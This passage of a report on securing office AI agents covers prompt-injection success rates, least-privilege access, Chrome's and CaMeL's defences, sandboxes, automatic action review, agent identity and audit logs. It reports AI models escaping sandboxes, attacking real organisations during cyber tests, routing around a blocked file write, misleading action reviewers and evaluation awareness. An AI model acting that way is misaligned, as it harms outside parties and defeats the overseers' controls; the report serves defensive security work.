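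An attacker who learns from each failure can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives, because later attempts are more likely to work. If a company notices the first attempt and blocks the sender, the attacker gets fewer attempts.

The risks to companies that use the same product are also not independent. Suppose 1,000 companies receive the same hostile invoice, and each has a 1% chance of harm. If the outcomes are independent, about ten companies will be harmed. If all the agents run the same model in the same harness and always react alike, there is a 99% chance that no company is harmed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is far worse for an insurer, a bank or the agent's developer.

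These rates do not measure how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary work. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, the agent always encountered the attack. If one invoice in 10,000 were hostile and 1% of hostile invoices succeeded, the risk would be one in a million per invoice. The tests do not measure how many hostile documents are in circulation, and that number could rise quickly if attacks became profitable. The amount of harm a successful attack does also matters. Anthropic found that all the successful attacks in its browser test were in low-severity scenarios, but a single changed bank account could cost a company more than it pays the clerk in a year.

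### Whether developers expect a complete solution

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent was immune. It described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

The Decoder suggested in July 2026 that Opus 5 might have solved the problem of hostile instructions in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September tests, Opus 5 with safeguards again had no failures in the browser, but without them attacks succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios. The protection came from the model and the surrounding software together, so a company that runs the same model in its own software cannot assume the same result.

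Training and detectors have made known attacks much less likely to work, particularly in the browser. But neither gives the model a reliable way to tell who has authority over it, and a new kind of attack may get past both. So a company that gives an agent access to its accounts also has to limit what the agent could do if an attack succeeded.

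## Limiting what an agent can reach

Limits on access also help when nobody is attacking. If the agent's account in the purchasing system lacks permission to approve payments, the agent cannot approve one, whether it has followed instructions in a hostile PDF, misread the clerk's request or taken a bad shortcut.

### Access held and access needed

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a computer's system calls and files ordinary tasks use. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The study recorded people and an agent working on the same OSWorld tasks, in applications such as browsers and code editors. The desktop offered more than 400 system calls and held over 100,000 files. The tasks used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than the desktop held.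 If that means at least a factor of 100, at least 99% of the files the agent could reach went unused.

The counts are only a rough guide to danger, because many of the unused files belong to the operating system, and one file containing a password matters more than thousands of those. But the counts do show that much narrower access would usually be enough.

Huang and colleagues record the files, devices and system calls an application uses while a person operates it, and the operating system then lets the agent use only those. A misled agent cannot add to this list because it has no part in writing it. The method falls short when agents work differently from people, for example by running scripts. Installing software and changing system settings need such irregular access that the researchers leave them to separate rules. They tested speed and memory use but did not measure how much harm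 the lists would prevent.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. For the invoice job, that is very little:

| | The clerk's own access | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything in her account | Read one folder of PDFs and write to one results folder |
| Websites | Every site where she is signed in | The purchasing system |
| Operations there | Whatever her role allows, perhaps including changes to suppliers' bank details | Search invoices and suppliers, save drafts |
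| Network | Almost any address | The purchasing system and the AI developer's servers |
| Time | Until she signs out | The length of the job |

The limit on operations is probably the most valuable, because the purchasing system enforces it on both clicks and API calls. But someone has to set it up before the agent starts. Chen and colleagues distinguish the moment when a failure becomes visible from the earlier stage that made it possible, often when someone connected the tools and granted permissions. At PocketOS, the agent's guess led to the deletion, but a token that covered the entire account had made it possible.

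### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

Google published its design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that the model that reads pages and plans each step is vulnerable to prompt injection, so other parts of the browser restrict what that model can do.

Before Chrome's agent works on a site, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. In each session, the agent may only read some sites, and may also click and type on others. If a clerk asks it to copy an invoice from a supplier's portal into the purchasing system, it could be limited to reading the portal but allowed to click and type in the purchasing system. Chrome does not pass the agent content from any other site, including adverts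 embedded in a permitted page.

This restores some of the separation between websites that browser agents weaken. If hostile text in the portal misled the agent, the agent still could not open the clerk's bank account in another tab or type her data into a form on an unrelated site. A web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. It also checks whether any new site is relevant before the agent goes there, even if the page started the navigation.

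Site limits do not prevent harm inside a permitted site. The purchasing system is one site, so a site limit cannot allow the agent to save a draft there while blocking it from changing a supplier's bank account. Webmail is even harder to protect because the hostile message, the clerk's private correspondence and the button for sending mail are all on one site. Google also first shipped a simpler version of the full design, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, and planned to adjust the rules after seeing how they affected real tasks.

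The second part, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that checks individual actions the planning model proposes, such as clicks. It compares each proposal with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page content. After a rejection, the planning model gets feedback and tries another plan, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

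In the invoice job, the checker could veto a click on "Change bank details", which has nothing to do with entering an invoice. It is less likely to catch a plausible mistake. If the agent picks Harlow Paper when the invoice came from Harlow Print, the action fits the request, and the checker does not have the PDF to check it against. Hostile text can still affect the checker indirectly, because the model proposing the actions has read the page. The checker is also a language model, so it can wrongly allow an action that a fixed rule would always block.

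Chrome adds a detector for hostile text and asks the user to confirm some sensitive steps. Its agent can sign in through Google's password manager without the model having direct access to the stored passwords. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries. But Parker gives no attack success rates for the complete design, so outsiders can assess the reasoning behind it more easily than how well it works.

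### Planning before reading

The planning model in Chrome still reads the pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that never sees them. The paper adapts CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents that call prepared tools, to computer use. This had seemed impractical because an agent normally has to look at the screen before choosing each click.

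Their planner turns the user's request into a complete program before the system reads anything on the screen, so the program includes branches for the situations expected. While the program runs, a second model reads the screen and returns the information the plan requires, such as the position of a button. A further check compares the observation with a condition in the plan and returns yes or no. The interpreter, an ordinary program, uses that answer to choose the next branch.

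A plan for the invoice job might check whether the invoice list is open, open it if necessary, find "New invoice", click it, and copy the number from the PDF into the right field. Real plans are long, averaging 213 lines on OSWorld, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of the plan went unused in any one run. In an earlier test with prepared tools such as "send email", CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines and five tool calls.

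In return, the design provides a guarantee that training and detectors don't, called control-flow integrity. The planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. If the plan has no step that emails a file, text on a page can't add one, because the planner never receives that text.

The agent becomes much less capable, though. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 62 of 109 tasks with the protection in at least one of five attempts. It solved only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 109 tasks appear to be the ones Sonnet solved without the protection, since adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default gives 139 of 369, which matches its unprotected score of 37.7%.

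The lower figure is more relevant to an office. A benchmark can reset the computer after each attempt and pick out the successful one, but five attempts at entering an invoice might leave several copies in the purchasing system. The unprotected score was lower than it could have been because the researchers allowed only 15 steps per task. Sonnet's published score was 58.1% with 50 steps.

The protected version of one small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored higher than the original (29.0% against 24.4%) because it had three attempts. On its first attempts alone, it scored 22.0%.

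Stronger planners should improve these results, because the choice of planner made a large difference, while three different models for reading the screen gave almost the same success rate on one set of 60 tasks. All the models were from 2025 or earlier. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while a variant that plans one step at a time without seeing the untrusted content used 29.6 times as many.

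The remaining weakness is that the plan depends on the second model's output. A deceptive page can make that output false, causing the interpreter to follow a branch meant for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the output with the page's structure and asking another model to confirm it, but some attacks got past both checks. The attacker can still trigger only actions in the plan, and a shopping plan gives them less opportunity to do harm than a plan for bank transfers.

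Similarly, if a supplier's PDF contains a false bank account number and the plan includes copying that number, the interpreter will copy it. The design is better suited to jobs like entering invoices, which follow much the same steps every time, so a planner can write them in advance. If the steps are in a document the agent has not read, such as the company's accounting guide, the planner cannot use them unless the clerk vouches for the guide and includes it in her request.

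### Sandboxes, accounts and credentials

An agent that runs commands needs limits outside the browser. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it contains Claude with a combination of process sandboxes, virtual machines, file boundaries and controls on outgoing network traffic.

A process sandbox applies the operating system's restrictions to a program and everything that program starts, so a script that the agent writes and runs has the same limits. A container gives the agent what looks like its own computer, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let the agent reach the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the agent better, but it uses more memory and takes longer to copy.

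An isolated environment often lacks the open windows, logins and half-finished documents that the agent needs. TClone copies the user's whole working desktop into a container. The agent works on the copy, and the user can then keep or discard the result. On desktop tasks, this approach was up to 1.9 times as fast as copying virtual machines. However, Huang and colleagues point out that discarding the copy does not undo an email or a payment. TClone closes outside connections when it makes the copy, and it can hold back external actions until someone approves them.

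Network limits are normally a list of addresses the agent may contact. They greatly reduce the harm a misled agent can do, because it cannot send files such as invoices to an unlisted server. The list has to be strict, because a permitted site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen files.

The administrator could give the agent its own account in the purchasing system, with permission to search and save drafts but not to approve or delete anything. The agent then could not use the clerk's existing session, and the company may have to pay for another account.

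Credentials can be limited in duration as well as scope. The token at PocketOS would have been useless if it had expired before the agent found it. But expiry offers no protection while a credential is valid, and the agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Restricting the token to the test environment would have protected the live database whenever the agent used it.

A company can also keep the credential away from the agent. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that credentials cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. For example, a program outside the sandbox could add the credential to each permitted request. The agent could still misuse its access through that program, but it could not give the credential to anyone else.

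Each of these limits makes the agent less useful:

| Limit | What it costs in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Read-only folder of PDFs | The agent cannot rename or sort the invoices |
| List of permitted addresses | It cannot look up a supplier's website or download missing software |
| Account that can only save drafts | The clerk has to approve invoices and add new suppliers |
| Credential that expires after an hour | A long job can stop partway, and the agent has to find out which invoices it has entered |
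| Credential outside the sandbox | Someone has to build and maintain the program that adds it |

Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from the company's security staff. According to Forkast, corporate compliance teams have complained that their tools for detecting suspicious activity on employees' computers cannot monitor what happens inside the agent's sandbox or virtual machine. The company may then have to collect records from inside that environment separately.

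### How agents compare with operating systems

Operating systems have had to contain untrustworthy programs for decades. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, called ring 0. Ordinary programs run in ring 3 and have to go through the kernel to open files or use the network. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents have taken over many of an operating system's functions without its protections.

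One study listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in widely used agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It found a close equivalent for 11 and none for 65, most of which were protections such as separate privilege levels and resource limits. Another 26 had counterparts, but these relied on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent could avoid by another path. The remaining 14 worked too differently for the usual reasoning about operating systems to apply.

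The title is a metaphor, because an agent on the clerk's computer runs in ring 3 like any ordinary program. The operating system can still keep it out of other users' files. But within her account, everything the model outputs has the same authority, whether it comes from her request or from a supplier's PDF.

The counts are a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, since a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege level. For 84 of the mechanisms, the researchers based their verdict on their own analysis of documentation and design. They also left out browser agents.

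A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force gives three criteria for judging a defence. A security check should cover every access, resist tampering by the program it governs, and be simple enough for someone to verify. A rule in the prompt fails all three, because the model may ignore it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can prove how the model will respond. A sandbox enforced by the host computer can meet all three. Designs like CaMeL meet the first two, but verifying them is harder.

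Li and colleagues also tested 25 of the mechanisms by running the same OpenAI model in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. With approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the working folder, but its command line did not. In all five runs the model used the command line to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Codex's default mode uses a sandbox in the operating system's kernel rather than a check in one tool.

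Helper agents also had more authority than they needed. In all 45 runs, a helper could write outside the folder if and only if the agent that started it could. In the invoice job, a helper that only needs to read scans could therefore change files if the main agent could. Five runs per condition are enough to show that helpers can have this excess access, but too few to estimate how often an agent will use it.

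### Limits against the agent's own choices

In the Gemini CLI runs, the model found another way to finish its task, with no hostile text involved. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. It argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Such behaviour harmed real companies during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. It also noted that OpenAI had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

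A fourth incident came to light in August, and Anthropic published an assessment of all four in September. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

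In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it thought that explanation was too generous. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that it was recklessly willing to cause harm to finish it. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the task.

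In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates do not apply to office work, because the tests involved hacking tasks and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But an office agent can also run into a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task, and a model that discounts evidence about real systems could discount a warning about a restricted folder.

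Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This supports Chrome's decision to keep most of the context away from its action checker. A network block is safer still because it does not depend on interpreting the model's reasoning.

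Isolation also has to match what the task permits. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. A list of permitted addresses would have limited the model's access without removing it entirely.

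*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) reports a test of this behaviour on more routine work. In more than 1,700 scenarios, Claude models worked on ordinary tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful, such as a file or a credential, placed outside. A second, stronger sandbox around the first protected real systems, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

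The results depend greatly on what counts as a failure. Recent models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found, without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to, in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in 12.7% of scenarios, and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and the newest models. Misuse has fallen sharply, but a company whose sandbox has a hole should still expect agents to find it fairly often.

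Clear instructions helped more than Anderson's criteria might suggest. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules and instructed the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. Adding a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check of each action reduced misuse to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Instructions are therefore worth including because they reduce how often an agent tests a boundary, but they don't enforce the boundary.

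The rates may also be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a separate set of behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, Anthropic's analysis linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate of misuse in real work could be higher than in Siren.

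According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the test rates are not probabilities for real use, and that the added measures cannot replace a correctly configured sandbox. The misconfigured tests are a good reason to check the configuration directly. Before the invoice job starts, an administrator can use the agent's account to try to open a forbidden folder, contact an unlisted address and approve a payment, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

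## Approving, identifying and recording an agent's actions

Limits set in advance don't settle every decision. An account that can only save drafts can still save a wrong one, and many companies will want agents to do more than save drafts. A person or program then has to approve particular actions as they come up. If an entry later turns out to be wrong, the company also has to find out whether the clerk or the agent made it.

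### What products stop to confirm

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers, asks for permission by default before opening any new website. Even on an approved site, it asks again before an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial or legal commitment, such as a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the tasks people can give the browser.

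Chrome's agent needs the user's consent to open any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. Parker explains that the agent also asks before signing in with a saved password, and "will try to pause" before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential step. The wording is cautious because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise such steps.

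Claude in Chrome refuses some actions even if the user wants them, including purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists others that always need explicit permission, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website. That information could well include a supplier's bank details.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the card a user sees before an agent acts through a connected app. The card names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny the action, allow it once or, in some cases, allow similar actions from then on. When a website needs a login, ChatGPT shows the site's address and a preview of the sign-in form, which a second model has checked for signs of phishing. Chrome's agent lists its steps in a work log as it goes, and the user can stop it or take over at any time.

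These confirmations are meant for drastic actions, so an ordinary wrong entry may never trigger one. A draft invoice for the wrong supplier doesn't send any money and is easy to delete. Even if the agent did ask for confirmation, the clerk would need to see the supplier's name and the amount next to the PDF, not just a card labelled "Save invoice", to notice that the agent had confused Harlow Print with Harlow Paper.

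### Why people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision requires judgment.

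Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

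The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on a live system may be more careful. The stakes stayed the same throughout the session, so they do not explain the decline during it. Part of the decline could occur because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up a larger share of those who reach the later ones.

Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that was nearly the same as allowing everything, such as one that let Claude run any Python program without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

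The invoice job would produce even more approval prompts than most coding work. A person approving every step for 200 invoices would make over a thousand decisions, nearly all of them about harmless actions.

### Letting a second model decide

The developers' main answer is to have another model review the agent's actions and interrupt the user only when necessary. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps.

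Claude Code can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. For other actions, a reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents because they can contain hostile instructions. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower check then reasons about them. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

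Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an early version missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

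OpenAI's version of automatic review checks only actions that would reach outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

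OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases of overreach in a separate test. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox. When an agent requests approval to operate a desktop application, OpenAI still sends the request to the user instead of the reviewer.

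Both companies built these reviewers for coding agents, to detect danger and missing consent. They do not check whether an invoice total is right. For the totals, the clerk's employer could ask her to make one substantial decision when all 200 drafts are ready, instead of a thousand trivial ones along the way. She would see a list with each supplier, amount and source PDF.

Products are not clearly moving toward having users approve an agent's plan before it acts. The older side panel of Claude in Chrome starts by presenting a plan for the user to approve, including the websites Claude will use. The Cowork panel replacing it has no such plan and uses automatic review by default.

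### Why an agent's click looks like the employee's

An agent working in the clerk's session uses her cookie, so the purchasing system records her as the author of whatever the agent saves.

In The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), Token Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, describes an agent it built for its own application. Token's server had no inherent way to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, so the company had the agent identify itself. It also recorded every step the agent took or tried to take, and stopped the agent from saving anything without the user's approval. Token could do this because it had written both the agent and the application, but the vendor of a purchasing system cannot do the same for every browser agent its customers use.

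Recording an agent's actions as its user's can undermine a common safeguard against fraud, in which one employee enters an invoice and another approves it. If both delegate the work to agents in their own sessions, the records will show that two people handled the invoice even if neither looked at it.

Four methods could help an application recognise an agent:

| Method | What it proves | Who has to adopt it |
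|---|---|---|
| A name in the user-agent string | Nothing by itself, since any program can send any name | The agent's developer |
| Signed requests | The request came from a particular developer's agent | The developer, and the website or its network provider |
| A separate account for the agent | Which account acted and what it was allowed to do | The employer, using software that permits such accounts |
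| A delegated credential | Which agent acted, for whom and within what limits | The developer, the employer and the application's owner |

A signature is harder to fake than a declared name. ChatGPT's cloud browser signs each web request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai check signatures automatically, so site owners only have to decide whether to allow the agent. The signing method, Web Bot Auth, is still a draft standard. The Hacker News points out that the draft does not cover delegation, so a valid signature shows that ChatGPT sent the request but not which employee it was working for.

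Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how Windows can give an agent its own account. But if the agent signs in to a purchasing system as a clerk, that system still records the agent's actions as the clerk's. The agent needs its own account in the purchasing system too.

The most complete answer would be a delegated credential, a token that names both the clerk and the agent and lists what the agent may do for her, such as save drafts until six o'clock. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging login tokens, RFC 8693, already has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf, but it is hard to get agents, company login systems and business applications all to use it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking for comments on how delegation to agents should work, in a concept paper on agent identity. Salesforce's reported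 plan to register outside agents would identify them only to Salesforce.

### Browser agents and a survey meant for people

An application that cannot identify an agent can ask whether the user is one. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of AI use in online surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested how agents respond. In February 2026, they told the browser agents of Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Perplexity to fill in a survey on attitudes to drones. One version of the survey was ordinary, one asked for a promise not to use AI, and one blocked copying and pasting. Each agent had 30 runs on each version: ten with a plain request, ten with an opinion to express and ten with an instruction to avoid detection, making 270 runs in total.

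| Version of the survey | Claude completed | Gemini completed | Perplexity completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asked for no AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Pasting blocked | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini refused every time because the consent form made clear that the researchers wanted answers from real people. Claude often completed the survey but refused whenever it was asked not to use AI. Perplexity went ahead despite that request in seven runs, each time choosing the answer that said it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. Telling the agents to avoid detection reduced completions of the ordinary version, from ten out of ten with the plain request to two for Perplexity, and from five to three for Claude.

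The survey also asked which AI tools the respondent had used. The agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, though two of those answers named ChatGPT instead of the right product. A purchasing system could easily add a similar question to its invoice form. The question would work only if the agent answered honestly, and a user could write a more detailed prompt telling it to lie, which Xu and Malkin did not test.

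The agents also left technical traces. Perplexity pasted its answers, so blocking paste defeated it. Claude's typing got past the block, but the text appeared without the keyboard events a browser normally reports. A site could check for missing events, but dictation software or a form-filling tool might also enter text without them. The completion rates are rough and may soon be out of date, because each combination was run only ten times and the products change every few months.

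### What a useful log contains

To investigate a wrong entry, a company needs to reconstruct what the agent was asked to do, what it had in front of it and what happened next. For invoice 4471, a useful record would have five parts:

| Part | Example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Enter the invoices in this folder as drafts" | Whether the clerk asked for this |
| Observation | The text of the PDF and the form, as the agent received them | Whether the agent misread the invoice or met hostile text |
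| Action | Enter €1,210 as the total and click "Save", with the time and the account | What the agent did |
| Approval | Allowed by the clerk, by a saved rule or by automatic review | Who let it happen |
| Result | The system saved the draft | Whether the action took effect |

Ordinary security software can show that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to connect to an address, but OpenAI (2026) notes that investigators must still work out why. OpenAI therefore combines alerts from this software with Codex's logs, which include the user's request, approval decisions, tool results and any connections the network rules blocked. An AI system compares the two and sends its analysis to the security team.

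Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a stream of events that a company can send to its own monitoring software. Each event has an identifier that links it to the user's prompt, so an investigator can collect everything Claude did in response to one request. The events record whether the user approved an action, rejected it or had already allowed it. Anthropic's summary does not mention the screenshots or page text that Claude worked from, so the company should keep the original PDFs.

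A log is also only as reliable as the program that writes it. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents write their own audit logs, whereas an operating system keeps its audit trail out of reach of the programs it records. All three agents they tested accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as if the user had written it. Copying events to a separate system as they occur reduces this risk. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes an append-only log, which accepts new events but does not allow changes to old ones. The agent's log can also be checked against the purchasing system's own records, which the agent does not write.

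In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that companies record a model's tool calls and its full input and output. It also suggested watching for failed calls, which can mean that someone is refining an attack. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes it more important to record actions and results.

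### Actions missing from company logs

Vendors have often offered new agent products to companies before audit or compliance logs could record what the agents did. When OpenAI offered Atlas to companies as a beta, the browser sent nothing to their compliance logs, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned them not to use it with confidential data. In March 2026, Anthropic's audit logs and data exports did not include Cowork's activity. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that customers who needed an audit trail should not enable Cowork for regulated work.

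Anthropic has since closed much of this gap for Enterprise customers. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta service that returns a transcript of each session, including prompts, responses and tool activity. The service does not yet cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through other companies' cloud services.

Other gaps come from where and how the agent works. A remote browser's traffic bypasses the monitoring equipment on the office network. If an agent runs one script that changes 200 rows of a spreadsheet, the log may contain a single command, and somebody has to compare the old and new files to see what changed. When a clerk uses an agent through her personal subscription, the company's logs may contain only entries under her own name.

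Companies have to turn on recording before employees start using the agent. Anthropic's *Visibility what you can measure* warns that they cannot fill in the missing records later.

### The privacy cost of full recording

A complete log of the invoice job would contain the suppliers' bank details, every page the agent opened and probably some of the clerk's private messages, captured in screenshots. It could also show how quickly she works and how often she asks for help. Anyone who broke into the log would find all this in one place.

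Anthropic's current defaults favour privacy. The event stream starts only when an administrator sets it up, and it omits the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls unless these are turned on. But the events always include the user's email address and the locations of connected folders, and an error message may repeat part of the request that caused it. Administrators cannot turn on full recording for sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, which send only basic details.

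A log with only basic details can show that Claude used a tool at 10:14 and that the clerk approved it, but not what amount Claude entered. For invoices, a reasonable compromise is to record the content of actions that change something, delete screenshots after a few weeks unless somebody reports an error, and restrict who can read the log. The company should also tell its employees what it records.

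### What administrators can control

According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all websites by default for Codex and allow only named ones, with separate rules for uploads and downloads. An approval for a site can last for one response or for a whole conversation, and the administrator decides whether employees may save permanent approvals. An employee's approval never overrides an administrator's block.

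For the invoice job, the administrator could allow only the purchasing system, block downloads, limit each approval to one response and turn off automatic review for that site. Like Chrome's site limits, these rules apply to whole sites, so the purchasing system still has to stop the agent's account from changing bank details.

Codex also applies policies in order, from top to bottom, and skips the rest once it matches one marked "Stops after match". An administrator who places such a policy above the company's general restrictions, as an exception for the accounts department, could accidentally remove those restrictions for that department. OpenAI provides a preview of the policy for any affected user, which should reveal the mistake.

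Other developers offer simpler versions. Anthropic lets Team and Enterprise administrators list the sites Claude in Chrome may or may not visit, and Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists similar policies for Chrome's agent. Google's pages are inconsistent about whether companies can use that agent yet. The help page lists it as unavailable for employer-managed accounts, while Google Cloud says eligible Workspace customers can turn it on.

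### Who answers for a wrong entry

If the agent enters €2,110 for invoice 4471 instead of €1,210 and the company pays it, the supplier will deal with the company, which has to ask for the extra €900 back. Whether the company can recover any loss from someone else depends on its contracts and on where the error began.

AI developers try to leave the risk with the user. "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Such a statement may not decide every claim, particularly if a product is defective or does not do what its maker promised. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity also left open whether a developer could be liable in other ways for its agent's actions. Since January 2026, California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system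 from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle how the parties should divide the loss.

The log can at least show who was in the best position to prevent the error:

| What went wrong | Where the evidence is | Who could most easily have prevented it |
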